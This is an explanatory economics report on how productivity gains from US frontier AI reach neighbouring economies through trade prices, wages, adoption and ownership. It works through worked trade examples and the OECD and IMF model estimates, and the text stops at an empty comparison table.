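# How gains from frontier AI in one leading country reach its neighbours and allies

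## What it means for a gain to reach a neighbour

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, comes mainly from a few companies in the United States. If these models make the United States much more productive, does a resident of Canada, Ireland or Japan become richer, and how? Firms in all three countries can buy most of the same software as their American competitors, but most of the profits from the models go to American companies, and foreign governments have no vote on who may use the technology.

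In this report, the leader is the country whose firms build the most capable AI, currently the United States. A neighbouring economy is a smaller one with close ties to the leader through trade, treaty or proximity. It need not share a border with the leader, so Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom, the EU states, Japan and South Korea all qualify. China appears in this report mainly as a rival supplier of AI.

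### Who leads in late 2026

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, October 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, assumes that American companies produce the most powerful models. The research institute Epoch AI has an index that combines many tests of ability. Every model at the top of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

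The neighbouring economies are much further behind in building models. The table uses 2025 figures from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from Stanford University's HAI institute.

| Economy | Notable AI models | Private AI investment (US$ billion) | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 285.9 | 1,953 |
| China | 30 | 12.4 | 161 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5.9 | 172 |
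| France | 1 | 4.4 | 84 |
| Canada | 1 | 4.3 | 79 |
| Germany | none listed | 3.9 | 92 |
| South Korea | 5 | 1.8 | 59 |
| Japan | none listed | 1.1 | 56 |

Ireland and Mexico do not appear in any of these rankings. The model counts are rough, because Epoch AI's staff choose the "notable" models by hand and credit a model to every country where one of its authors works. The investment figures leave out government money, which matters a lot for China and less for the others. Even so, the differences are too large for these limitations to explain. Private AI investment per person in 2025 was a little over $800 in the United States, about $100 in Canada and $9 in Japan.

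The gap in funding has probably widened since. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that venture investors put $515.8 billion into US companies in the first nine months of 2026, and that 82.7% of it went to AI companies. That is about $427 billion, roughly equal to the OECD's total for venture investment of every kind worldwide in all of 2025 (*Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*), though the two figures come from different compilers.

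Compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI, is similarly lopsided. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of all AI compute installed since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, which leaves under a fifth for everyone else. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

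By some measures, the American lead in ability is small. In March 2026 the best American model was ahead of the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. It is hard to know what 2.7% means in practice, but a delay in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by about four months. One of them is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July, the analyst Chris McGuire called it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Winter-Levy and the two co-authors call the gap between the best systems and such cheap alternatives the "frontier premium".

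America's commercial lead over China in AI is far bigger than its technical one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. So a firm in Leeds or Osaka can run a model close to the frontier without paying an American supplier, but most of the money customers spend on AI models still goes to the United States.

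### Profits from selling AI and productivity from using it

People often conflate two gains from AI that can end up in different countries. One is the profit of firms that sell AI (model developers, cloud companies and chip designers). The other is the extra productivity of firms and people that use it.

Suppose an accounting firm in Toronto pays an American company $200 a month for each accountant's AI subscription, and each accountant then gets through an extra $1,000 of work a month. Of that $1,000, $200 leaves Canada and $800 stays, at least initially, shared among the firm's owners, staff and clients. If every accounting firm in the city buys the same subscription, competition will probably push fees down and clients will end up with most of the $800. The American company could also raise its price, and the more its product outperforms the alternatives, the more it can charge before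 the accountants switch. At $900 a month, Canada would keep only $100 per accountant.

Some evidence suggests that users currently keep a lot of the value from AI. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, which is the value people get from the tools beyond what they pay for them, reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools are free or nearly free. The same report collects studies of firms in which AI raised the productivity of software developers by 26% and of customer support staff by 14% or 15%, and the output of marketing teams by 50%. These gains are on particular tasks, mostly ones with easily measured output, so they are not forecasts of national income. The report describes the evidence for whole economies as early and mixed.

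AI use is also spread much more evenly across countries than AI production. Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in generative AI use, at about 28% of the population, compared with 61% in Singapore. A country can evidently build little AI and use a great deal of it. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers such as the EU, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

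The sellers' profits don't all stay with the leader either. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI credits those models to both Britain and the United States. The London salaries are British income. The profits belong to the shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, most of whom are American but some of whom are British pension savers. Investors in the United Kingdom also put $20.7 billion of venture capital into AI firms around the world in 2025, according to the OECD, while British AI firms received only $13.8 billion. London funds may be managing money for owners in other countries, so this is weak evidence about what British residents own, but it shows that a country can have a claim on AI profits without building the models.

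### Ways of measuring "richer"

Economists have several measures of whether a country is doing better, and AI could easily move them in different directions.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Ten accountants at ten desks finish 100 tax returns a week. If the firm adds two accountants and two desks and finishes 120, its TFP has not changed, because its inputs also rose by 20%. If the original ten finish 120 with better software, TFP has risen by 20%, less whatever the software costs. Economists who predict that AI will raise productivity usually mean TFP.

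Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what people and machines produce inside a country, whoever owns the result. Gross national income (GNI) is what the country's residents earn, including earnings from abroad and excluding what foreigners earn inside the country.

A foreign-owned investment can raise a country's GDP without raising its GNI. For example, a family in Boston builds a holiday cottage in an Irish village and lets it to American tourists for €30,000 a year. Guests book online and collect the key from a box by the door. A local cleaner charges €4,000 a year to look after the cottage, and drops another client who paid the same to make time for it. Ireland now produces €30,000 more lodging and €4,000 less of other cleaning, so its GDP is €26,000 higher. That €26,000 is the Boston family's profit. Leaving tax aside, Irish residents earn what they earned before, so Irish GNI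 is unchanged.

Foreign-owned data centres are similar to the cottage, since they are expensive to build and need few people to run. Google announced in November 2025 that it would invest $6.4 billion in cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029. German builders and electricity suppliers will earn something from this, and German customers may get a better service. But the profits from renting out the computers will count towards German GDP and American GNI. In Ireland, the extreme case, GDP includes so much foreign profit that it is a poor guide to what residents earn.

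Even GNI is incomplete, because it matters what the money will buy. The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. When they improve, the same exports pay for more imports. Real income per head, which is what the average resident can buy with their income, therefore depends on output, on trade prices and on payments to and from foreigners. For a country with roughly balanced trade, a reasonable approximation is:

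growth in real income per head ≈ growth in output per head + (imports as a share of GDP × percentage change in the terms of trade) + change in net income from abroad per head, as a percentage of GDP per head

If AI raises output per head by 2% in a country where imports equal 40% of GDP, a 5% worsening in the terms of trade would cancel the whole gain, because 40% of 5% is 2%. The terms of trade might worsen like this if AI made the services the country exports cheap everywhere. If the same country made no use of AI but its terms of trade improved by 5% because AI made its imports cheaper, its residents would be 2% better off without being any more productive. A study that reported only GDP would show a 2% gain in the first case and none in the second.

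Real income per head comes closest to answering the question about the Canadian, Irish or Japanese resident. But it is an average, so it can rise while call centre workers or junior programmers lose their jobs. It also leaves out almost all the value of free tools, such as what a Canadian student gets from a free chatbot, just as American GDP leaves out most of the $172 billion of American consumer surplus.

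### Absolute and relative gains

A neighbour gains in absolute terms if its residents become richer, and in relative terms if it keeps pace with the leader. Much of the disagreement about AI and smaller countries comes from people using the same words for both.

Suppose income per head is 100 in the leading country and 80 in its neighbour. For ten years the leader grows at 4% a year and the neighbour at 2%, which brings them to 148 and about 98. The neighbour's residents are 22% richer, but their income has fallen from 80% of the leader's to 66%. These figures could be cited honestly as evidence that the gains reached the neighbour or that AI left it behind.

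A neighbour can also be richer than before without AI having caused the whole gain. If it would have grown at 1% a year without AI, it would have reached about 88 anyway, so AI accounts for only 10 of the 18 points it gained. When a study reports a gain, it is worth checking whether the gain is measured against today's income or the income the country would have had without AI.

Segal's pessimism about the middle powers is a relative claim. Segal expects that they will never catch up if AI development keeps needing colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. This may well be right, but countries that never catch up with the leader can still become much richer than they are now, and the hope of gaining by spreading AI through the economy requires only that.

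I think the strongest reason to care about the relative gap, apart from national pride, is that foreigners help set the prices of some things a country needs.

A hospital in Toronto recruits from the same pool of doctors as hospitals in Buffalo, so if American salaries rise by half, it must pay more or lose staff. A change in relative income alone can therefore leave its patients worse off in absolute terms. Much the same applies to AI researchers, houses that foreigners want to buy, and military equipment. The leader's income makes little difference for groceries or haircuts.

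### The channels

A gain in the leading country can reach a neighbour through the prices of what the two sell each other and the wages that result. It can also arrive as technology, with an effect that depends on the adoption lag (the time between a technology's use in the leading country and its use elsewhere) and the intensity of use (how widely and deeply people use it once it arrives). Workers can benefit by moving to the leading country or working remotely for its firms, and those who move can send money home. The neighbour can also receive income from owning shares in AI companies, or from taxing them unless they use profit shifting, which means booking profits in a low-tax country rather than where the work or sales take place. Faster growth at the frontier could alter all of these channels. Several also depend on foreign access to the best models, which the US government briefly cut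 off in June 2026. A neighbour's ability to bargain over that access depends on its fallback (what it gets if negotiations fail) and on whether it controls a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that withholding it stops production elsewhere.

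## How foreign productivity changes a neighbour's prices and wages

A Canadian firm can gain from American AI without using it. If AI halves an American engineering company's cost of producing a drawing, and the company cuts its price, its Canadian customers save money. But a Canadian company that sells the same kind of drawing has to match the lower price. Economists have argued since the 1950s about which effect matters more when a large trading partner becomes more productive.

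The analysis starts from comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo set out in 1817. A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make by giving up less of other things than its trading partner would. Even a country that is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something, so it still has something worth exporting.

### Two countries and two goods

In a simple example, a leading country and a neighbour have 100 workers each. A worker in the leading country can make 2 services or 1 machine, while a worker in the neighbour can make 1 service or 2 machines. People in both countries spend half their income on services and half on machines, so a good index of their welfare is the square root of the product of the services and machines they consume.

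Without trade, each country puts 50 workers into each industry. The leader produces 100 units of services and 50 machines, and the neighbour produces 50 units of services and 100 machines. Both score about 71, the geometric mean of the two quantities.

With trade, the leader makes only services, the neighbour makes only machines, and each makes 200 units. People spend equal amounts on the two goods, so one service trades for one machine. Each country exports half of what it makes, consumes 100 services and 100 machines, and scores 100.

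In case A, AI doubles the leader's output of services to 4 per worker. The two countries now produce 400 services and 200 machines. Total spending on services equals total spending on machines, so a service costs half a machine. The neighbour keeps 100 machines and trades the other 100 for 200 services, which gives it a score of √(200 × 100), or about 141. The leader ends up with the same bundle. A worker in the neighbour still makes 2 machines, but that wage now buys 4 services instead of 2.

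In Case B, AI raises the leader's machine output from 1 to 4 per worker and leaves its service output unchanged. Both countries must now give up 2 machines to make one service, so neither has a reason to trade, and each again splits its workers between the two industries. The leader gets 100 services and 200 machines and scores 141. The neighbour goes back to 50 services and 100 machines, and its score falls from 100 to 71. Its workers are as productive as before, but they can no longer trade one machine for one service.

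In Case C, the leader's services double, as in Case A, and the neighbour also uses AI to double its machine output. Together the two countries make 400 of each good, one service again trades for one machine, and both countries score 200. The neighbour's adoption helps the leader too, because it makes machines cheaper.

In case D, the leader's output of services doubles, but one company controls the AI and keeps charging foreigners one machine per service. The neighbour still trades 100 machines for 100 services, so its score stays at 100. The leader receives the same 100 machines as before and keeps 300 services, so its score is 173.

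| | Machines the neighbour gives up per service | Leader's score | Neighbour's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 2 | 71 | 71 |
| Trade, no AI | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A: leader's services double | 0.5 | 141 | 141 |
| B: leader's machine output quadruples | 2 | 141 | 71 |
| C: A, and neighbour's machines double | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| D: A, but the old export price stays | 1 | 173 | 100 |

One formula gives the neighbour's score in all four cases:

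neighbour's score = 50 × machines per worker ÷ √(machines paid per service)

AI abroad helps the neighbour if it lowers the cost of producing what the neighbour buys, and hurts the neighbour if it lowers the cost of producing what the neighbour sells. The neighbour gains in the first case only to the extent that sellers lower their prices.

The example exaggerates the size of the effects because it assumes that each country imports half of what it consumes. If imported services that AI can perform made up 2% of a country's spending, halving their price would raise its real income by only about 1.4%.

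### How likely is the bad case?

The economist John Hicks raised Case B in a lecture at Oxford in 1953 to explain why Europe was chronically short of the dollars it needed to pay for American goods. According to Johnson's *Increasing Productivity, Income-Price Trends and the Trade Balance*, Hicks argued that American technical progress strongly favoured substitutes for imports and so imposed a real loss on the rest of the world. In the same lecture, Hicks conjectured that if a country's productive capacity expanded uniformly, its trading partner would gain. Kemp (2009), in *An inaugural conjecture*, notes that this holds if people in the growing country keep dividing their spending in the same proportions as they get richer. In the example, the neighbour would also gain if AI doubled the leader's output per worker in both industries, reaching 141 as in Case A.

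Fifty years later the worry had reversed. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, asked what would happen to the United States if China became more productive. In the paper's numerical model, which is the source of the example above, both countries gain when China gets better at producing its own export good. But if China gets much better at producing America's export good, trade stops and American income per head falls by half.

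Samuelson thought this version overdramatic and added a milder one with a third good that both countries make. In this one, China doubles its productivity in that good and takes over the industry. Trade grows, but Americans lose 20.6% of their real income. Even so, Samuelson warned that a democracy that tries to defend itself by blocking imports may be "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot".

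A bigger improvement in the leading country is not always worse for the neighbour. Before AI, a worker in the leading country could make 2 services and swap them for 2 machines, so raising that worker's machine output from 1 to 2 does not affect the neighbour. At 3 machines per worker, the leader starts to make some of its own machines and the neighbour's score drops to 82. The score is lowest, at 71, when the leader makes 4 machines per worker. Past that, the leader is so good at making machines that the neighbour does better by selling services instead. At 8 machines per worker the neighbour's score is back to 100, but by then all of its machine workers have had to become service workers.

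Several economists replied that Samuelson's loss was possible but unlikely. In *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan expected China and India to improve mostly in low-end computer services that Americans already bought from them, which would help the United States. They also argued that countries with similar skills tend to sell each other different varieties of the same service, so new skills abroad need not lower the price of existing exports.

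The first reply is weak for AI because frontier models are good at programming, legal drafting and financial analysis, which are high-end exports of London and Dublin. The second is stronger because a London firm's advice on English law isn't a close substitute for a New York firm's advice on American law. But AI may make the routine work of both firms much cheaper.

di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014), in *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, tested Samuelson's worry in a model of 75 economies. They compared two futures in which China's average productivity grows by the same 14%. If every Chinese industry improves equally, other countries gain 0.01% on average. If China instead catches up in its weakest industries, they gain 0.42%, and the United States and most other rich countries also do better. The reason is that there are many sellers in the world. China's strong industries, such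 as clothing, are ones in which many countries do well, while few are good at its weak ones, such as computing machinery. As China gets better at making scarce things, it becomes less like the average supplier.

Nine of the 75 countries in the model are still worse off than they would be if China did not trade. Honduras, which exports a lot of clothing, loses the most, at 0.27% of real consumption.

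Estimates of the actual effects of China's growth are similarly small. In *A global view of productivity growth in China*, Hsieh and Ossa (2016) found that this growth did not reduce any country's real income by more than 0.2% in their sample from 1995 to 2007. In an earlier version, they estimated that trading partners gained 0.1% on average.

These results make a Samuelson-style loss of 20% look very unlikely for a whole country, but I wouldn't put much weight on them for AI. The productivity estimates di Giovanni and colleagues used cover 19 manufacturing industries, so they miss trade in software and professional advice, where AI's effects are likely to come first. AI could also raise productivity in a few of those services by much more than 14%.

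### Growth that spreads through export prices

Case A has a more optimistic counterpart in *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002), which models a world where each country makes its own set of products. A country that builds up capital faster than average makes more of the same products and has to cut its prices to sell them. Its foreign customers gain, and the return on further investment at home falls. In the long run all countries grow at the same rate, though some stay richer than others. If this mechanism is strong, a leading country can't keep growing faster than the rest forever.

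In a study of 79 countries from 1965 to 1985, those that grew 1 percentage point a year faster because they were accumulating capital saw their terms of trade worsen by about 0.6 points a year. If a leading country grew 1 point a year faster than everyone else in this way for ten years, its output would end up about 10% higher than otherwise, and its exports about 6% cheaper relative to its imports. A neighbour that spends a tenth of its income on those exports would gain roughly 0.6%, so prices pass on only a small part of the leader's growth.

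The evidence is also fragile. The raw data show no relationship between growth and the terms of trade. The 0.6 appears only when Acemoglu and Ventura isolate the growth of countries that started out poor relative to their potential, and they urge caution about it. The raw correlation may be weak partly because, in their model, a country with better technology makes more kinds of product, which raises its export prices. An American company that uses AI to produce more of the same reports will probably have to sell them for less, but one that uses AI to invent a new drug won't.

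The leader can even lose from its own progress. Samuelson's appendix considers buyers who barely increase their purchases when a price falls. With such buyers in Case A, the price of a service would fall to a quarter of a machine. The neighbour would score about 178 and the leader about 89, less than before it had AI. (These scores use the harmonic mean, the index that fits such buyers.)

### Whether sellers pass savings on

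Samuelson's model assumes that competition forces prices down along with costs, and it sets aside temporary profits from patents and monopolies on knowledge. Those profits may be large for frontier AI, which a few companies sell.

Sellers with market power can still pass savings on to customers. In one version of Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a monopolist makes each product and charges a fixed percentage over cost, so prices halve when costs halve. In Case D, the neighbour gets nothing because the seller doubles its markup. If the seller passed on half of the saving, a service would cost three quarters of a machine and the neighbour's score would be 115.

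As with the Toronto accountants' subscriptions, the customer's next-best choice limits the markup. In the example, a neighbour that made its own services would give up 2 machines for each, so a monopolist could charge almost that much and push the neighbour's score down to nearly 71. If an open-weight model lets the neighbour's workers make 3 services each instead of 1, the neighbour would give up only two thirds of a machine for each service it made. The monopolist then can't charge more than that, and the neighbour scores at least 122, even if it buys every service from the monopolist. The four-month lag of open-weight models therefore matters for prices.

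Savings from AI often reach foreign customers only if both the AI developer and the firm using its models lower their prices. An American law firm may get AI at a low price and still bill a client in Toronto at its old hourly rate. Whether it lowers that rate depends on competition among law firms, which the price of AI models does little to change.

### Wages inside the neighbour

The example treats all of a country's workers as identical, so it can't show who gains and who loses. Bhagwati and colleagues have a simple model of these gains and losses when firms buy services from abroad over the internet, which is much like renting an AI agent from an American company.

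Say firms in the neighbour buy 100 hours of analysis from local analysts at $50 an hour, and an American AI service starts to do equivalent work for $40. The analysts have to accept $40. At that price the firms want 120 hours, and they buy the extra 20 from the AI service. They save $1,000 on the first 100 hours and gain about $100 from the extra ones. The firms' owners are about $1,100 better off and the analysts are $1,000 worse off, so the country gains about $100 overall.

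In another model by Bhagwati and colleagues, everyone gains because workers who used to provide the service move to other industries at the same wage and pay less for the service as customers. This outcome depends on how easily workers can change industries. Bhagwati and colleagues cite a 2001 study by the economist Lori Kletzer of American manufacturing workers who lost their jobs between 1979 and 1999. About two thirds found work within two years. Roughly half of those earned about as much as before or more, and the rest took pay cuts of 15% or more.

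### Which neighbours sell what

Britain and Ireland are the most exposed to falling service prices. Britain earns more from exporting services than goods, and finance, consulting and legal work make up a large part of its service exports. Ireland's biggest service export is computer services, sold mostly by American-owned companies. If prices for these services fell, much of the loss would come out of foreign shareholders' profits and Irish corporate tax revenue, and less out of Irish wages.

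A small third country added to Case A illustrates what is at stake for Britain. This country sells services, and its workers start out as productive as the leader's. When the leader's AI halves the price of services, the country's score falls from 100 to 71 if it doesn't adopt AI. If it adopts AI and doubles its own output, its score rises to 141. A country that sells services therefore has to adopt AI quickly to avoid losing, while a country that sells machines gains from the leader's AI even without adopting it.

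Germany, Japan and South Korea mostly export goods, such as machinery, cars and electronics. Some goods are complements to AI, meaning that demand for them rises as AI gets cheaper or better. South Korea makes memory chips for AI servers, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making equipment. Canada sells energy and minerals, which data centres and the power grids that supply them need. Mexico assembles servers as well as cars. If the AI boom raises the prices of these exports, the countries selling them gain from the higher prices and may also gain from cheaper imported services. They would lose some of that gain if data centre construction slowed.

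Their position could get worse if AI made American factories much more productive, which would be closer to Case B. A modest improvement might do little harm, as in the example, where the leader's machine output has to more than double before the neighbour loses anything. Few countries fit into just one group. Canada, for example, has a large financial industry in Toronto, and Germany exports business software. To estimate the net effect on any country, economists have to add up gains and losses across many industries, as the OECD and the IMF have tried to do.

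## What multi-country models of AI estimate

Two teams of economists, one from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab and the other from the IMF, have estimated AI's effect on incomes around the world using models that include trade. Both teams expect every group of countries to gain something and the United States to gain more than most. They differ widely on Mexico, mainly because they predict its use of AI in different ways. The OECD team also tested whether a country could benefit without using AI, by importing cheaper goods and services. For most countries, the benefit was close to zero.

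### From tasks to industries

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, start by estimating how much AI will raise TFP in each industry of each country over ten years. Their formula is:

industry's TFP gain = gain on a task when workers use AI × share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with × rise in the share of firms using AI

Suppose AI makes workers 30% more productive at the tasks it can help with, those tasks make up half of an industry's work, and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points. The industry's total factor productivity (TFP) then rises by 30% × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. In a country where the share of firms using AI rises by only 5 points, the same industry's TFP rises by 0.75%.

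The 30% comes from experiments that compared workers with and without AI tools. Gains ranged from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding, and Filippucci and colleagues averaged the three most precise estimates, which left out the largest gains. They count the whole 30% as TFP because a worker who finishes sooner also uses an office and a computer for less time. If AI saved only labour, the gains would be about 60% as large.

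The multi-country models take the share of tasks from published ratings of whether a 2023 language model could help someone do each task at least 50% faster. About half of the work in IT services and finance passes this test, compared with 10% to 20% in construction. A looser version also counts tasks that would pass if a company built extra software around the language model.

AI use is the hardest part to estimate. Filippucci and colleagues want to count only firms that regularly use AI to produce their main goods or services, not firms where someone occasionally drafts an email with it. By this definition, about 4% of firms in the average OECD country used AI in 2024. The figure was about 7% in Ireland, 6% in the United States and 0.2% in Mexico.

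The model is based on the assumption that AI use in every country follows the same S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and levels off when 80% of firms use AI. Countries where fewer firms use AI today are further back on the curve, so small differences now become large ones later. At the fastest speed considered, the share of firms using AI rises in ten years from about 6% to 63% in the United States and from about 1% to 29% in Chile.

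The three main scenarios differ in the speed of the curve and the test of tasks they use. The gains are additions to annual growth in real income per head, averaged over ten years.

| Scenario | Earlier technology that sets the speed | US adoption of that technology after ten years | Tasks AI can help with | Range of gains in OECD countries (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23% | Strict test | 0.03 to 0.4 |
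| Central | Computers and the internet | 40% | Looser test | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 60% | Looser test | 0.2 to 1.2 |

AI adoption may be faster than the central scenario assumes. In official surveys, the share of businesses using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States, and Filippucci and colleagues calculate that adoption would follow the fast scenario if it kept growing at this pace. They still prefer the central scenario because they expect firms to need years of investment in data, skills and reorganisation before AI becomes part of their main work.

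### Adding trade

The industry gains go into a trade model that covers 45 industries in 76 countries and a combined "rest of the world". OECD tables for 2019 show how much each industry buys from every other industry in every country. The Turkish car industry, for example, buys metals, plastics and business services from Turkish and foreign suppliers. If AI makes one of those suppliers more productive, its prices fall, Turkish cars become cheaper to make, and buyers everywhere adjust their purchases.

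Workers in the model can move between industries but not between countries, while machines and buildings stay in their original industry. Car makers can't easily replace steel with plastic, but they can replace one country's steel with another's. Buyers switch between supplier countries most readily for products such as oil and less so for specialised ones.

The model leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity attracts, so Filippucci and colleagues multiply its results by 1.5. Without this adjustment, the largest gain in the central scenario would be about 0.63 points a year instead of 0.95.

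They divide each country's gain into three parts:

- The domestic contribution is what households gain when their own country's industries become more productive. German households gain from AI in German car factories, and also when AI in the German chemical industry makes Chinese plastics cheaper and those plastics end up in German cars.
- The foreign contribution is what households gain from AI in other countries' industries, through cheaper imports.
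- The allocation effect is the change in a country's real income as its producers win or lose sales to foreign competitors. It can be negative.

### Results by country

In the central scenario, gains range from 0.1 to 0.95 points a year, with the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg near the top. A gain of 0.95 points a year for ten years would leave income per head about 10% higher than without further AI adoption. Ireland, the United Kingdom and Israel are also towards the top, and other figures in the paper imply about 0.8 points a year for the United Kingdom and Israel. Mexico is near the bottom at roughly 0.1 points a year, or about 1% over ten years.

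Estimated gains differ between countries partly because their industries differ. The industries where AI can help most (IT, telecommunications, media, finance and professional services) make up 20% to 40% of the economy in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only about 10% in Mexico. Differences in how much countries use AI matter more. If every country used AI as much as the United States, even the countries that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, compared with about 0.1 at their own rates of use.

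Gains from cheaper imports are 3 to 4 points for Ireland and Luxembourg, which import a lot of IT and professional services, and 1 to 1.5 points for Mexico, Colombia, Greece and Latvia. These must be ten-year totals, because no country gains more than 0.95 points a year overall. In Mexico, cheaper imports account for at least half of the total gain, but Mexican producers lose some sales to competitors in countries that use more AI.

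The Mexican result is among the least reliable in the paper. No official survey measures Mexican firms' AI use in a comparable way, so Filippucci and colleagues predicted the 0.2% from Mexico's income, internet use, research spending, education and data centres. They used the pattern in countries with comparable surveys, which are mostly European. In an OECD survey of employers, Mexican firms' AI use was closer to that of American firms, but the survey ran online and asked a looser question.

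The same method put the share of Indian firms using AI at 0.04%. Filippucci and colleagues mostly used 9.3% instead, because other surveys suggested that Indian firms use AI about 50% more than American ones. They made no such correction for Mexico. If Mexico's true share were 1%, as in Chile, then in the fast scenario it would reach 29% instead of less than 10%, and the gains from Mexico's own AI would roughly triple.

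### If one country uses no AI

Filippucci and colleagues estimated how much a country could gain from AI abroad by assuming, for one country at a time, that its firms adopted no AI while firms in every other country did. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3% over the decade.

An example with round numbers shows how cheaper imports can bring such small gains. A small country spends 30% of its income on imports and uses no AI. Foreign AI makes those imports 6% cheaper, which would be worth 30% × 6% = 1.8% of income if nothing else changed. But the country's exporters now compete with cheaper foreign products. To keep selling, they have to lower their prices, which requires lower costs, including wages. If wages fall by 5% relative to wages abroad, imports are only 1% cheaper relative to local wages. The country then gains 30% × 1% = 0.3% of income,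 because the allocation effect offsets the other 1.5%.

How far wages have to fall depends on how easily customers can buy elsewhere. In Case A of the earlier two-country example, the neighbour gained as much as the leader without using any AI, because it was the only country selling machines and customers always spent half their income on them. In the OECD model, customers can buy similar machines from other countries.

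British and Israeli producers are especially vulnerable because about 40% of their countries' exports come from the industries where AI can help most. Without AI, each country would lose about 0.2 points a year from reduced competitiveness, cancelling most or all of its gain from cheaper imports. The net result is milder than the outright loss for the service exporter in the earlier example, partly because Britain also buys services that AI makes cheaper.

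Ireland would still gain 0.14 points a year without using AI, because it imports so much. That is less than half of the 0.3 to 0.4 points a year that cheaper imports would otherwise bring. Luxembourg would keep only 0.03 points. Norway and Australia would lose a lot of competitiveness because buyers can easily replace their oil and minerals with another country's.

Trade statistics could make these gains look too small. When a French company buys software services from Microsoft's French subsidiary, the sale counts as French even if most of the work took place in the United States. Filippucci and colleagues corrected for this by treating income from foreign-owned companies' software, research and other intangible assets as payment for imports. In the five countries where the correction matters most, including Ireland and the United Kingdom, the no-AI gain rose from 0–14% of the full gain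 to 4–20%. They consider this an upper limit.

In a shorter article on the same results, Filippucci and colleagues conclude that countries can't "free ride" on AI use elsewhere. The test supports this for a country that uses no AI while all its competitors use it, but it doesn't show what would happen if only American firms used AI. A neighbour's import prices would then fall by less, but its exporters would also face fewer competitors that use AI. Since every real country will use some AI, the more useful lesson is that a country whose firms use less AI than their competitors will lose part of what it gains from cheaper imports.

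### Learning from trading partners

Firms may also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers. A shop that buys from a warehouse company with AI-run logistics, for example, may start using similar software to manage its own stock. Filippucci and colleagues model this by adding to each industry's AI use:

extra rise in AI use = strength of learning × sum over countries with higher AI use of (purchases from that country as a share of the industry's output × that country's lead in AI use)

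If a Mexican industry's purchases from American suppliers equal a tenth of its output and American AI use is 6 points higher, the United States adds 0.6 points times the strength of learning.

Nobody has measured how strong AI spillovers between countries are. For the version of their model with weak spillovers, Filippucci and colleagues borrowed the strength from a study of how patenting in one country encourages patenting in others. The effects in that version were small, and Mexico's adoption increased the most.

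They thought this might be too weak, because AI would still spread much faster in Greece than in Mexico, which has far closer ties to the United States. For the strong version, they raised the strength of learning until the projected rise in AI use in Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica matched that of the EU countries with the smallest gains. This required learning about six times as strong as in the patent study.

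Under this assumption, Mexico's income gain triples, to about 0.3 points a year. The gains in the other three Latin American countries rise by 40% to 90%, and those in Greece and several Central and Eastern European countries by 30% to 40%. Most other countries gain little, and the ranking of countries hardly changes.

The tripling of Mexico's estimated gain therefore comes mostly from the assumption that its firms take up AI as quickly as those in the slowest EU countries, and is not evidence that they will. The calculation includes the software and know-how that foreign-owned firms get from their head offices, but not what exporters might learn from their customers. Many Mexican factories supply American companies, which could require them to use AI.

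### The IMF's estimates

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with less detail about trade and more about how economies adjust over time. The model has three broad sectors and eight groups of countries. Its households decide how much to save, its firms decide how much to invest, and its central banks adjust interest rates.

Instead of predicting how many firms will use AI, Cerutti and colleagues scale an estimate for the United States:

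TFP gain = US gain × exposure relative to the US × preparedness relative to the US × access to AI

Exposure is the share of jobs in occupations whose skills overlap a lot with what AI can do. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, workforce skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 in the main scenarios, meaning every country can get the chips, data and models it needs.

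They assume a US gain over ten years of 1.5% in the low case and 4.3% in the high case. Economists disagree widely about this number. Daron Acemoglu estimates about 0.7%, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 6.8%. Most of this gap comes from the share of tasks they expect firms to find profitable to give to AI within a decade, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel.

The two models' results need converting before they can be compared, because Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF report how much higher GDP will be after ten years, while Filippucci and colleagues report percentage points of income growth a year. The table shows the IMF team's high case, with the low case in brackets.

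| Country | Filippucci and colleagues: income, points a year | Country's group in the IMF model | Cerutti and colleagues: GDP after ten years | The same in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
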